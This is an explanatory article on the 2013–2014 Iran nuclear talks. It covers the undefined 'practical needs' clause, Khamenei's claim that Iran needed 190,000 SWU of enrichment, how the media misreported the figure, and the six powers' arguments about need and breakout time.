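# Iran's claim that it needed 190,000 SWU of uranium enrichment, and the dispute over "practical needs"

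## The 2014 talks and the phrase "practical needs"

Between the autumn of 2013 and July 2015, Iran negotiated with six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) over the size of its nuclear programme. The hardest question was how much uranium Iran could enrich. Enriched uranium fuels most of the world's power reactors, but uranium enriched further can be used in a bomb. Iran said it wanted enriched uranium only for fuel. In an interim agreement of November 2013, the two sides decided that a final agreement would allow Iran an enrichment programme "consistent with practical needs", but they did not define the phrase. In July 2014, less than two weeks before the deadline, Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, put the country's need at 190,000 separative work units, at least nineteen times what its working centrifuges could do in a year.

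### Enrichment and the separative work unit

Natural uranium is mostly a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element that differ slightly in mass. About 99.3 percent is U-238 and about 0.7 percent is U-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs depend on. Enriching uranium means raising the share of U-235. Power reactors use uranium with up to about 5 percent U-235 and weapons use more than 90 percent, according to Rauf in *Iran's nuclear programme and international concerns*. Some small research reactors use fuel with almost 20 percent.

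Iran enriches uranium with gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin at very high speed. Engineers first turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Inside the spinning cylinder, the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, and the gas nearer the centre comes out slightly richer in U-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators pipe many of them into a cascade. Iran's cascades had 164 or 174 machines each. *Agreeing on Limits for Iran's Centrifuge Program* (Glaser, Mian and colleagues, 2014) describes a cascade as a line of stages, each made up of machines working side by side. Each stage sends its richer gas up to the next stage and its poorer gas back down, for another pass or for disposal as waste.

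The separative work unit, or SWU, measures the work needed to split a batch of uranium into a part richer in U-235, which the operator keeps, and a poorer part, which the operator discards. It takes more SWU to make more fuel, to enrich it further, or to leave less U-235 in the discarded part. Both a reactor's yearly fuel requirement and an enrichment plant's yearly output can be measured in SWU. Dividing the reactor's requirement by the yearly output of one centrifuge gives the number of centrifuges needed to supply it.

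That number depends heavily on the model. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, does between 0.7 and 1 SWU a year. It is based on a machine that Pakistan gave up in the mid-1980s, which was itself based on a Dutch pilot-plant design. Glaser and colleagues estimate that Iran's second-generation IR-2m has about five times the IR-1's output. Modern commercial plants typically use machines that do at least 10 SWU a year, and the newest centrifuge of the European consortium Urenco does about 100.

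A cascade that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which seven are U-235. To reach 3.5 percent U-235, a plant has to remove 800 of the other atoms, which leaves seven in 200. To get from there to 90 percent, it has to remove only about 192 more. (A real plant also loses some U-235 in its waste, but the first step still removes far more atoms than the second.) Making reactor fuel therefore does most of the enrichment needed for bomb material. Glaser and colleagues estimate that about 1,500 SWU would turn uranium enriched to 3.4 percent into enough material for one weapon, whereas a year's fuel for a single large power reactor takes roughly 100,000 SWU. Even a modest nuclear electricity programme thus needs a far larger enrichment plant than a bomb does. Breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one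 bomb once it decided to, shrinks as capacity grows.

### What Iran had in mid-2014

Iran had 300 centrifuges in 2005. *The Iranian Uranium-Enrichment Challenge* (Arms Control Association, 2014) puts the number at about 19,000 by 2014. Most were in the main plant at Natanz. Another 2,710 were at Fordow, a deeply buried site revealed in 2009, and 328 more IR-1s were enriching uranium in a pilot plant at Natanz. Only a little over half of the total were running. In the table, the machine numbers and the capacity of the operating centrifuges come from Glaser and colleagues. The capacities of the idle machines are calculated from the same estimates of output per machine.

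| Centrifuges | Number | Cascades | Capacity (SWU a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1, operating | about 10,000 | 60 | 7,000 to 10,000 |
| IR-1, installed but idle | about 8,000 | 48 | 5,600 to 8,000 |
| IR-2m, installed but idle | about 1,000 | 6 | 3,500 to 5,000 |

The Arms Control Association's own figure for the operating machines, about 9,000 SWU a year, is within the range. If Iran had run all the centrifuges it had installed, its capacity would have been between 16,000 and 23,000 SWU a year, about a tenth of what Khamenei said the country needed.

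Iran had very little present need for this capacity. Its one nuclear power reactor, the 915-megawatt Bushehr plant, ran on fuel that Russia supplied under a contract lasting until 2021. Iran also had the 5-megawatt Tehran Research Reactor, which makes medical isotopes. Iran had used its low-enriched uranium mainly as raw material for that reactor's fuel, and by 2014 it had stockpiled enough uranium enriched to almost 20 percent to run the reactor for at least another decade. Neither reactor needed new Iranian enrichment that year. The enrichment plants kept working, however, and in May 2014 Iran held 8,475 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 5 percent or less, according to a summary of the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2014), a report by the UN's nuclear inspectors. Any argument for more capacity had to rest on reactors Iran had not yet built or on the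 need to fuel Bushehr after the Russian contract ended.

### How the United States gave up on zero

The dispute over Iranian enrichment began in 2002, when the world learned that Iran was secretly building the Natanz plant. France, Germany and the United Kingdom opened talks the next year, and Iran suspended key parts of the programme for a time. The George W. Bush administration held that Iran should not operate a single centrifuge. The talks failed, Iran resumed enriching, and the UN Security Council demanded that it stop and imposed sanctions when it did not. By then China, Russia and the United States had joined the three European countries. Americans call the group the P5+1, for the five permanent members of the Security Council plus Germany, while Europeans call it the E3+3 or E3/EU+3.

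The position that made an agreement possible developed outside the group, in secret meetings between Americans and Iranians in Oman. The first, in July 2012, broke down over whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its members a right to enrich. According to Eizenstat's *How MIT experts helped Obama broker the 2015 Iran nuclear deal*, the Americans answered that Iran had a right to import enriched uranium but not to make it. President Obama then changed course, having concluded that Iran would never sign anything without what the diplomat William Burns called "some limited form of domestic enrichment" in his memoir, quoted in the *Washington Examiner* article *Biden CIA pick led secret 'back channel' negotiations for Iran deal*. In March 2013 Burns flew to Muscat and told the Iranian deputy foreign minister, Ali Asghar Khaji, that the United States was open to limited enrichment.

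Khaji asked the United States to recognise enrichment formally as Iran's right, not merely to permit it, and Burns refused. The Iranian account is much the same. Ali Salehi, then Iran's foreign minister, later quoted Khaji as telling the Americans that without such recognition "we can't enter negotiations with you", in an account carried by Informed Comment (2015). So by the spring of 2013 the United States was ready to accept enrichment in practice, but the two sides still disagreed about whether Iran had a right to it. Diplomats can often find wording that leaves such a disagreement unresolved.

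Burns (2015) acknowledged in the *New York Times* that this was a second-best outcome for Washington. In a perfect world, he wrote, Iran would have had no enrichment, but nobody could "wish or bomb away" what its engineers had learned. According to Eizenstat, Obama expected military strikes to set the programme back by three years at most, and the other five powers already favoured allowing some enrichment. Iran also had reasons to compromise. Its oil exports and the value of its currency had each fallen by about half under sanctions, and Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in June 2013 on a promise to settle the nuclear dispute by negotiation. He could defend limits at home as long as the centrifuges kept running.

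The wording dates from that autumn. Laurent Fabius, then France's foreign minister, recalls in *Inside the Iran Deal* (2016) that his Iranian counterpart, Javad Zarif, came to Geneva in October with a plan consisting of a common objective, a first phase and a final step. In the final step, Iran would go on enriching at Natanz and Fordow on mutually accepted terms. On 7 November the American negotiator Wendy Sherman gave her partners a draft with the same three parts, which the Americans had worked out with Iran without telling them. Fabius objected to it on five points. One was that the draft did not address long-term enrichment, which Iran wanted free of conditions. The six powers revised the text, Zarif protested, and the meeting broke up. Negotiators returned to Geneva on 20 November, compromised on the language about a "right" to enrich, according to Eizenstat, and reached an agreement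 at four in the morning on 24 November. The word "mutually", which appears twice in the finished clause, may come from Zarif's plan, and the limits that follow it may come from Fabius's objection, but only the successive drafts could prove either.

### The clause, phrase by phrase

Most of the E3+3 and Iran's *Joint Plan of Action* (2013) concerns a six-month freeze. Iran would stop enriching above 5 percent, dilute or convert its stock of 20 percent material, and install no more centrifuges. In return, some sanctions would be paused. American officials valued the relief at $6 billion to $7 billion at most. Burns said in *An Interview with Ambassador William J. Burns on Iranian-American Negotiations* (2016) that after 35 years of hostility, a full settlement would have been impossible without this intermediate stage.

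The last page lists what a final agreement would contain. One item is "a mutually defined enrichment programme with mutually agreed parameters consistent with practical needs". The programme would have agreed limits on the scope and level of enrichment, capacity, where Iran carries it out, and stocks of enriched uranium, "for a period to be agreed upon".

"Mutually defined" gave each side a veto, so neither the six powers nor Iran could settle the programme alone. The agreement strengthened that veto by providing that nothing was agreed until everything was. American officials relied on this rule within hours. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on First Step Agreement* (2013), they said that the United States did not recognise a right to enrich, and that the next six months would determine whether Iran could have "some type of limited enrichment capability".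 The preamble mentions a right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, which each government could interpret as it pleased. Iran's negotiator Abbas Araghchi made this point on television, in remarks MEMRI translated in *The Geneva Joint Plan Of Action* (2014). He said Secretary of State John Kerry could interpret the matter however he liked, because Iran already had the right and was not waiting for anyone to confirm it.

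"Practical needs" is the only standard in the clause, and its meaning depends mostly on the word "practical". In *Avoiding Stalemate in the Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2014), Robert Einhorn, a former State Department adviser on arms control, took the phrase to mean the needs "of a realistic program, not the hypothetical needs of an aspirational one". That reading is sensible, but the clause itself doesn't say this. Oddly, the preamble describes the same programme as one with "practical limits", which are different from needs.

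The list of limits reflects the six powers' worry about a bomb. Enrichment level, capacity and stocks all affect breakout time, and the location of a plant affects how easily anyone could stop it. Yet the negotiators did not say what should happen if Iran showed a real need for more capacity than the six powers considered safe.

The closing phrase made the limits temporary. Once the period ended, Iran's programme would be treated like that of any other treaty member without nuclear weapons, which was a large part of the appeal for Iran. The six powers got restraint for the years that worried them most, provided the period was long. In the U.S. State Department's *Background Briefing on P5+1 Negotiations* (2014), an official said the American side wanted a duration in "double digits".

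### What the negotiators left open

Iran and the six powers had not said whose estimate of Iran's needs would count. Early in 2014 Sherman testified that a civil programme did not need the Fordow plant or the heavy-water reactor under construction at Arak. Araghchi replied that Iran gave nobody permission to decide such things for its people and said, "This decision is ours and relates to our independence." In June Zarif said in an interview published by Common Dreams (2014), "We're not going to redefine our practical needs." The practical-needs test would not restrain Iran if it alone could define those needs, but "mutually defined" would mean little to Iran if the six powers could overrule it.

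The negotiators also had not fixed a date for measuring Iran's need. In 2014 it was close to zero. Russia's contract to supply fuel for Bushehr would expire in 2021, and if Iran then chose to make that fuel itself, it would need about ten times the enrichment capacity it was operating in 2014. Iran's parliament had also adopted a longer-term goal, in a nonbinding 2005 resolution, of enough fuel for 20,000 megawatts of nuclear power. The choice of date was tied to the length of the agreement, because limits lasting ten years or more would still be in force in 2021. A cap based on 2014 needs would then hold Iran below the capacity it said it would want.

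American officials argued that no country without nuclear weapons needed industrial-scale enrichment, because anyone could buy fuel on the open market. The interim agreement gives them some support, since it lists the supply of modern nuclear fuel to Iran as part of the final settlement. But it also lists an Iranian enrichment programme, and it doesn't specify how far imports should reduce that programme. Iranians could point to 1984, when, according to Common Dreams, the State Department acknowledged that it had asked other suppliers not to cooperate with Iran on nuclear matters.

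Outside observers disagreed about whether such a loose standard could help. Einhorn thought it could, because discussing reactors and fuel would be less confrontational than demanding that Iran remove centrifuges, and might lead the Iranians to see how little enrichment they needed. Crisis Group, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict, argued in *Iran and the P5+1* (May 2014) that negotiators would not get far by trying to define practical needs, because needs are open to interpretation and the two sides interpreted them differently. Events that summer bore out Crisis Group's warning, and Einhorn himself told Al-Monitor (2014) that enrichment capacity was the hardest single issue in the talks.

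The six-month agreement took effect on 20 January 2014, according to the IAEA's *Status of Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2014), and so ran out on 20 July. The parties could renew it by mutual consent, and they had allowed themselves up to a year from November 2013 to conclude a final settlement and begin carrying it out, but all of them treated 20 July as the target. On 12 July, eight days before that date and a day before Kerry was due in Vienna, American officials told reporters that the enrichment figures coming from Iran's leaders "go far beyond their current program". The United States was insisting that Iran shrink that programme.

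## Iran's case for 190,000 SWU

Khamenei had given the largest of those figures five days earlier. On the evening of 7 July 2014, while negotiators were meeting in Vienna, he told senior officials in Tehran, including President Rouhani, that the other side wanted Iran to settle for 10,000 SWU of enrichment capacity. He said Iran's officials put the need at 190,000. Most of the reasoning came from Ali Akbar Salehi, head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, who gave interviews the next day, and from a website close to the government, which published a longer justification a week after the speech.

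### What Khamenei said

The official French account on Khamenei's website, Leader.ir's *Audience accordée aux responsables de divers appareils administratifs et militaires* (2014), gives both figures in SWU and attributes the Iranian one, "at least" 190,000, to nuclear officials. It omits a sentence about timing that appears in the translation in The Iran Primer's *Latest on Nuke Talks* (2014). Khamenei said Iran might not need the capacity that year, or in two or five years, "but this is our absolute need and we need to ..."

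The adjective describing Iran's need is less certain than the number. Al-Monitor's *Chief of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization clarifies nuclear needs* (2014) uses "the final need of the country" where most English versions use "absolute". "Absolute" suggests a refusal to bargain, while "final" suggests a level the country expects to reach eventually. "Final" fits better after a remark about the years ahead, but the difference is too small to support much of an argument.

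Khamenei also said that the West had started at 500 and 1,000 SWU before moving to 10,000. He introduced this with a proverb about an opponent who threatens you with death so that you will be happy with a fever. *Iran's Leader Reveals Nuclear Secrets* (HaghighatNejad, 2014) cites a source close to the negotiations who confirmed that the Americans had proposed these numbers. If so, the Americans had moved in private from almost nothing to roughly what Iran's working centrifuges already did in a year. By Khamenei's account, the remaining dispute was over whether Iran's capacity could grow.

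### Two errors in the coverage

Many of the first reports gave the figure in centrifuges instead of SWU. TASS's *Iran to need 190,000 nuclear centrifuges in future* (2014) has the mistake in its headline. Moghtader and Dahl's Reuters story, *Iran's Supreme Leader calls for more enrichment capacity*, quoted Khamenei as asking for 190,000 centrifuges, although the same quotation gives the Western offer in separative work units. The Jordan Times printed the story with "190,000 SWU". Salehi complained that Western media had distorted the speech, according to EA WorldView's *Supreme Leader's Office Uses Gaza Crisis to Highlight "Resistance"* (2014), and the text on Khamenei's site supports his complaint.

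The mistake was easy to make. Khamenei had said that 10,000 SWU was the output of about 10,000 of Iran's older centrifuges, and the two numbers are close for the IR-1. But Iran did not intend to reach 190,000 SWU with IR-1s. Salehi told the Iranian Students' News Agency (*Iran needs 190.000 enrichment SWUs for N. plant annual fuel*, 2014) that Iran counted in SWU because the number of machines depended on the model. Iran Watch's *Iran's Atomic Chief Outlines Country's Enrichment Need in TV Interview* (2014) lists the outputs he claimed for several models, and Young Journalists Club's *Salehi* (2014) adds two more. The first row of the table uses the IR-1's actual performance, and the other rows use Salehi's claims. Dividing 190,000 SWU by each machine's output gives the machine counts.

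| Centrifuge | SWU a year per machine | Machines needed for 190,000 SWU |
|---|---|---|
| IR-1, actual output | 0.7 to 1 | 190,000 to about 270,000 |
| Older generation, design output | 3 | about 63,000 |
| IR-2m and IR-4 | nearly 6 | about 32,000 |
| IR-6 | 10 | 19,000 |
| Most powerful model under test | 24 | about 7,900 |

Salehi said the most powerful centrifuges were four years from mass production. Experts told The Guardian this was far-fetched, since Iranian technicians had struggled for years to perfect even the IR-2m (*Iran needs greater uranium enrichment capacity, says Ayatollah Ali Khamenei*, 2014).

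Correcting the unit makes the demand sound more modest than it was. "Fewer than 10,000 centrifuges" is close to the number Iran was already running, and EA WorldView presented it as an end point the West should have considered. But the advanced machines did not solve the problem for the six powers, because breakout time depends on total SWU, and 7,900 of these machines could produce bomb material as quickly as 190,000 good IR-1s.

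The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, had the unit right but the date wrong. It quoted Khamenei as saying that "in two to five years that is the country's absolute need". That puts the need between 2016 and 2019, while Russia would still be supplying Bushehr. In Al-Monitor's translation, the need might "not be for this year, or two years, or five years", and the versions in The Iran Primer, the Guardian and the Reuters story agree. Salehi's remarks the next day are also consistent with this later date. He told the Young Journalists Club that it was "our real need, the most basic need, in an 8-year outlook", and in his television interview he tied those eight years to the end of the Russian contract. The Peninsula's version made a claim about the 2020s look like a plan for immediate expansion.

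### Why Iran wanted to make its own fuel

Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, argued in Al-Monitor's *How much nuclear power does Iran need* (2014) that Iran had to work out the best mix of energy sources for its growing economy before it could determine its practical needs. On this view, the fuel Iran was using in 2014 did not determine those needs, just as a country plans its power stations for future demand as well as this year's. Enrichment plants are also slow to build. Salehi said in April 2014, in remarks carried by Trend's *AEOI* (2014), that Iran was still eight years from being able to make one year's fuel for Bushehr. If he was right, a country that wanted its own fuel when the Russian contract ended would have to start building capacity well before then.

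The fullest statement of the case appeared on 14 July on NuclearEnergy.ir. *Khamenei's Ominous Nuclear Infographic* (2014), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank critical of the talks, says the site was believed to be run by the Iranian state. As summarized in The Iran Primer's *Iran's Practical Nuclear Needs*, the Iranian writers calculated that Bushehr needed 190,738 SWU a year and said plainly that Iran would not need this capacity until 2021. They gave four reasons for not buying the fuel.

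Iran first argued that it could not trust foreign suppliers. It had part-owned the European enrichment consortium Eurodif without receiving its share of the output, and in 2009 it could not get fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor and eventually made its own. The second episode helped Iran's case more because it was recent and showed that Iranian engineers could replace a foreign supplier.

The writers next used an estimate from Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, to argue that if Iran built the 20 reactors it planned, an interruption in fuel could cost it $4 billion a year, or about $200 million for each idle reactor. But by the writers' own arithmetic, 190,000 SWU would fuel only one reactor, so an enrichment plant of that size would prevent about a twentieth of the loss.

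Their third reason partly answers this. They treated industrial-scale enrichment as a technological goal worth pursuing even if Iran imported the fuel for its later reactors, because a country that had mastered the technology could respond if its supply were cut off. This is a reasonable policy, and other countries keep industries going for similar reasons. But it fits less well with a test of "practical needs", because if industrial-scale enrichment itself counts as a need, any country that wants it can claim to need it, however many reactors it has.

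The last reason was to gain skill in making the fuel itself. Enrichment yields a gas, which a factory must then turn into solid pellets, seal inside metal rods and bundle into assemblies that fit a particular reactor. Iran was not yet making fuel rods for power plants, and the aim was for its scientists to learn how, so that they could step in if imported supplies failed. But making rods takes no separative work, and Iran could have learned to do it with imported enriched uranium, so this reason makes a much stronger case for a fuel factory than for 190,000 SWU.

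The paper tried to answer safety and legal objections to using Iranian fuel in the Russian-built reactor at Bushehr. On safety, it cited Iran's tests of fuel assemblies for the Arak reactor and suggested testing Bushehr fuel in the Tehran Research Reactor. On the legal side, it said Iran was already negotiating with Russia about making the fuel in Iran, and could in any case slightly modify existing designs. But Mark Fitzpatrick, a former State Department official then at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, told the Guardian that using home-made fuel in Bushehr would be "terribly unsafe".

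The writers closed by warning that cutting enrichment back to "a symbolic and meaningless program" would in effect scrap the whole fuel cycle, which employed thousands of Iranian scientists. This concern has little to do with how much electricity Iran would use, but it explains why an offer of a small pilot plant plus imported fuel had so little appeal in Tehran, even if the imports were secure. King's College London's *How big is 190,000 SWU?* (2014) found the plant Iran wanted very small compared with the enrichment programmes other countries were expected to have in 2020.

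Iranian officials also argued that Iran had a right to enrich uranium. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the "inalienable right" of its members to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, but it does not mention enrichment, so the Americans could deny that the right covered it. According to Fashtami's report for the news agency Trend, Salehi invoked Iran's membership of the treaty in his April remarks. Rouhani promised in the meeting with Khamenei on 7 July never to give up the Iranians' inalienable rights. This argument is in tension with the argument from need. If the treaty gives Iran a right to enrich as much as it likes for peaceful ends, Iran does not have to justify the amount by calculating how much fuel Bushehr uses. But by agreeing in 2013 to a programme "consistent with practical needs", Iran had accepted that it would have to do so for some years. The appeal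 to Article IV still mattered for what would happen after the limits expired.

### An order, an opening bid or a red line

Several diplomats told Reuters that Khamenei's speech had surprised the Iranian delegation in Vienna. One Western diplomat said the delegation appeared "taken aback", and two Iranian sources agreed. Khamenei had said the previous December that he would leave the details to the diplomats, and Zarif had told members of parliament that he would keep the negotiating figures secret even if they impeached him for it. HaghighatNejad could not tell whether Khamenei was dictating terms to the negotiators or giving them political cover to stand firm.

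A Western intelligence analysis obtained by Reuters took the first view. According to the analysis, Khamenei had not coordinated his remarks with the negotiators and meant to "cut off their ability to negotiate effectively", despite saying he trusted them. In the Reuters story by Moghtader and Dahl, Fitzpatrick similarly concluded that the Iranian team could compromise on transparency and the timing of sanctions relief but had no authority to accept cuts in enrichment. Farzaneh Roostaee, an Iranian journalist writing for the reformist site Rooz Online, also blamed Khamenei for deadlocking the talks, according to the Belfer Center's *Farzaneh Roostaee takes both sides to task* (2014).

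In the Arms Control Association's *Tough Talk from Tehran*, Kelsey Davenport wrote that Khamenei had said nothing new in his speech and set no new red lines, since Iranian officials had been talking for weeks about fuel needs after 2021. Fitzpatrick agreed that the Iranians had been saying the same thing in private, but he complained that saying it in public "boxes in the negotiators", because any lower figure they later accepted would look like a retreat from the Supreme Leader's position.

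Others read the figure as a bargaining position. Gareth Porter, a journalist sympathetic to Iran's case, argued in IPS's *Khamenei Remarks Show Both Sides Maneuvre on Enrichment* (2014) that both sides had opened with demands they knew were hopeless so that they could later trade concessions. The six powers had proposed 500 to 1,000 SWU and Iran 190,000. King's College London suggested that Khamenei might expect the other side to negotiate the figure down, noting that it was too high for Bushehr alone and far too low for the fleet of reactors Iranian officials talked about. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, titled its 2014 commentary *Iran's Highly Enriched Bargaining Chip*.

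Iran's earlier numbers give this reading some support. In April 2014 Salehi said that Bushehr needed 50,000 first-generation (IR-1) centrifuges. Before Khamenei's July speech, an unnamed Iranian official told Reuters that each power plant needed at least 100,000 IR-1s. Kimball and Davenport's *Iran's Claims About Its Practical Needs for Uranium Enrichment* called the official's claim an opening negotiating position. At the IR-1's real output, Salehi's figure equals 35,000 to 50,000 SWU and the official's equals 70,000 to 100,000 SWU. Khamenei's figure was therefore 3.8 to 5.4 times Salehi's and 1.9 to 2.7 times the official's. But Salehi may have been assuming the IR-1's design output of 3 SWU, in which case his April figure was already 150,000 SWU. He also gave the same fuel requirement for Bushehr, 30 tonnes of enriched uranium a year, in April 2014 and January 2015. The changing totals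 could reflect loose arithmetic as easily as a bargaining strategy.

People close to Khamenei said his speech set a red line. A relative told Reuters that Khamenei had wanted to state his limits publicly so that neither side would misunderstand them: "Now everyone, whether Iranian or non-Iranian, clearly understands what is negotiable". Ali Akbar Velayati, a former foreign minister who ran a research centre advising the Supreme Leader, said on 29 July that he hoped for an agreement within the lines Khamenei had drawn. Ali Vaez of Crisis Group also thought the speech set red lines, and regretted it because making them public would not help narrow the gaps.

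Iran's next moves fit the view that Khamenei had set a red line better than the view that he had ordered his negotiators to concede nothing. Within about a week they made a proposal that included, for the first time, a "modest reduction" in enrichment, according to the Belfer Center's *Negotiations are extended and other news* (2014). They would hardly have done so if Khamenei had forbidden any cut. His position on Fordow also turned out to leave room for compromise. He had ridiculed the demand to close the site, but that same week Salehi proposed turning it into a research centre and a back-up for Natanz, which would keep it open but not as a production plant. Khamenei had set a goal for enrichment but left the date vague, which some analysts saw as another opening for compromise. None of this rules out that he would eventually have settled for less than 190,000 SWU, since a negotiator can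 call a number a red line precisely because he expects to trade it.

### The list of October 2014

After missing the July deadline, the two sides extended the talks to 24 November. On 7 October, a week before Kerry was due to meet Zarif again, Khamenei's website published a graphic listing eleven conditions for an agreement. Al Arabiya's *Khamenei issues 'red lines' ahead of nuclear talks* (2014) words one of them as "the absolute need for Iran's uranium enrichment capacity to be 190,000 SWU". An English version that Israel National News reproduced has "final need" instead and mistakenly gives the figure as 190 SWU, which is less than the output of two cascades.

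The other conditions included keeping Fordow, "which cannot be destroyed by the enemy", and letting Iran's nuclear scientists work without being stopped or slowed. They also barred officials from bargaining over nuclear achievements and kept matters such as ballistic missiles out of the talks. FDD's *Khamenei's Expanding Nuclear Redlines* (2014) traced five of the eleven points to a graphic the Supreme Leader's office had issued in the spring, and argued that Iran was using the extra time to add demands. Khamenei had first mentioned the 190,000 figure in July, and parliament had endorsed it within days of the speech.

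In July Khamenei had presented the number as his officials' estimate and said the need might be more than five years away. The October wording dropped both qualifications and made the estimate a condition for signing. Even then, he seems to have cared more about Iran's right to enrich than about how fast it enriched. IranWire reported that month that he would not let negotiators suspend Iran's right to enrich under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but had allowed them to look for ways to slow the centrifuges while appearing to preserve that right.

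Salehi repeated the figure on 24 November, the day the second deadline passed, saying Iran would need 190,000 SWU within eight years. In January 2015 he gave the clearest account of how Iran meant to reach that capacity, in AFP's *Iran nuclear chief insists on enrichment ahead of talks* (2015). He said Iran was ready to expand in stages, and that the six powers could "set the first step but we want to set the last step." He wanted the restrictions to last less than ten years, while the powers wanted ten to twenty. Under his terms, the powers could slow Iran's expansion for a few years but would have no say over the programme's eventual size.

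## The six powers' case: small needs, and a limit set by breakout time

American and European officials argued that Iran had no use for a plant of 190,000 SWU, and that a plant that size could make bomb material faster than any government could react. The second argument would have been just as strong if Iran had owned a dozen reactors waiting for fuel and therefore needed the plant.

### How little Iran needed

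Before Khamenei's speech, Kimball and Davenport of the Arms Control Association had found that none of Iran's reactors needed Iranian enrichment for the time being. The Tehran Research Reactor was already stocked with fuel, and Russia had promised in 1992 to fuel Bushehr for its whole life. The additional reactors Iran was discussing with Russia were at least a decade away. Kimball and Davenport advised the six powers to ask Iran to give up about half of its 10,000 working IR-1 centrifuges. Early in the year, the Arms Control Association's *Toward a Final-Phase Deal With Iran* had put sufficient capacity lower, at 4,000 centrifuges or fewer, and Einhorn also settled on about 4,000.

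These estimates cover the reactors Iran had, and the ones it planned would need more enrichment. Iran said it would build four small research reactors, and Einhorn thought a fraction of its existing capacity could fuel them. Glaser and colleagues estimate that a 10-megawatt research reactor, the size Iran was designing for a site near Shiraz, takes about 1,500 SWU a year. The unfinished Arak reactor would take another 1,500 if Iran converted it to enriched fuel and ran it at 20 megawatts. Four reactors of the Shiraz size plus Arak would therefore need about 7,500 SWU a year, which was roughly the capacity of Iran's working centrifuges and about two to three times that of 4,000 IR-1s. But the Shiraz reactor was still being designed, and Glaser and colleagues point out that the plan would give Iran more research reactors of that power than any other country without nuclear weapons. Four thousand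 IR-1s was a fair estimate of what Iran needed for the next few years, but not of what it would need for everything it had announced.

Western officials took a harder line than the arms control experts. They told Reuters that enrichment at home was not a "need" at all, because Iran could buy cheaper and better fuel from Russia and elsewhere. They were using the word differently from Kimball and Davenport, who measured Iran's need by the fuel its reactors would use that nobody else was going to supply. Under the officials' definition, a country that can buy fuel never needs to enrich, however many reactors it has.

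Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator, said at a hearing on 29 July 2014 that she reminded the Iranians in every negotiation that they could get all they needed on the open market (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Iran*, 2014). Senator Ron Johnson asked whether a country with a purely peaceful programme had any reason to enrich. Sherman agreed that it had none, but said this was true of virtually every country, and that several enriched anyway, including some of America's closest allies. She still held out the possibility of a very limited Iranian programme for "practical specific needs". It is hard to see what those needs were if Iran had no need to enrich. She was franker with journalists, telling them that Iran could choose to have no domestic programme, but that the interim agreement envisaged a "small, discrete, limited program" if Iran wanted one (Iran Watch, *Remarks by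 Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs Wendy R. Sherman*). In practice the Americans were offering some enrichment because Iran would not sign without it, and they used "practical needs" as a reason to keep it small.

Iranian officials objected both to being told to rely on other countries and to the small scale of enrichment proposed. "People should not tell us you have to rely on us," Zarif said in June, according to Global Issues' *Zarif Reveals Iran's Proposal for Ensuring Against "Breakout"* (2014). "It is 30 years too late." In August, deputy foreign minister Majid Takht-Ravanchi warned that Iran would not shrink its capacity to a "toy enrichment" programme, according to The Iran Primer.

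### The case for no enrichment at all

Many people argued that Iran should be allowed no enrichment because it had no need for it. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told Angela Merkel that his position was "Zero enrichment, zero centrifuges, zero plutonium". The Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, argued that Iran had no clear need even for modest enrichment. Johnson told Sherman that Iran would enrich only because it wanted the threat of a weapon. In the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Robert Menendez, called 190,000 "beyond the pale", although he mistook it for a number of centrifuges.

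Obama's officials agreed that zero enrichment would be the best outcome. *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran*, Einhorn's March 2014 paper for Brookings, explains why they did not insist on it. Einhorn argued that Iran already had the knowledge, equipment and money to build a bomb, so dismantling every centrifuge would delay a restart but not prevent one. If Washington insisted on zero, the other five powers, which accepted a limited programme, would blame it for the deadlock, and the sanctions would weaken. Congress's position was less clear. Eighty-three senators signed a letter demanding that Iran never have a uranium or plutonium path to a bomb, and Einhorn suspected that so many signed because the wording left open whether they meant zero enrichment.

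The legal case for zero enrichment was also weaker than it sounded. Sherman corrected Johnson, who believed that the Security Council had barred Iran from enriching. The Council had told Iran to suspend enrichment until it gave assurance that its programme was peaceful, and had anticipated that Iran might then resume.

### The number the six powers wanted

The six powers never published a common figure, and the figures reported in the press varied widely. In June 2014 Fabius told French radio that there could be "a few hundred centrifuges", but the Reuters report in Egypt Independent said he might have been describing only France's position. The Los Angeles Times (2014) attributed the demand to Western officials in general. By mid-July, Reuters reported that American and European negotiators wanted a number in the low thousands. The Arms Control Association's *Bridging the Uranium-Enrichment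 Gap* gives the six powers' position at the end of that month's talks as about 1,500 IR-1s. All these figures are well below the 10,000 SWU that Khamenei said the West wanted Iran to accept.

Russia seems to have differed from the others, though nobody said publicly how. On 8 July, Fabius told the French parliament that the group had been "homogenous" until a few days before, when Russia and other members began to take different approaches, according to The Iran Primer. A spokesman for the European Union insisted that the six were still united. On 14 July, the German foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, said they had agreed that day on a single position to present to Iran. Washington continued to demand some reduction. In a September government message held by the National Security Archive, American officials urged other countries to tell Iran that it had to cut its existing enrichment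 to get a deal.

### From separative work to breakout time

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, made the second argument ten days after Khamenei's speech, in his commentary for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He accepted that 190,000 SWU could in theory fuel power plants, but objected that it would also let Iran enrich uranium to bomb grade before anyone could stop it.

Breakout time is the separative work needed to enrich one bomb's worth of uranium, divided by the work a plant can do in a year. This calculation uses the IAEA inspectors' figure for one bomb's worth, 25 kilograms of U-235, which is the amount in about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Producing that from 3.4 percent uranium takes about 1,500 SWU. A plant with a capacity of 190,000 SWU a year does about 520 SWU a day, so it would need about three days.

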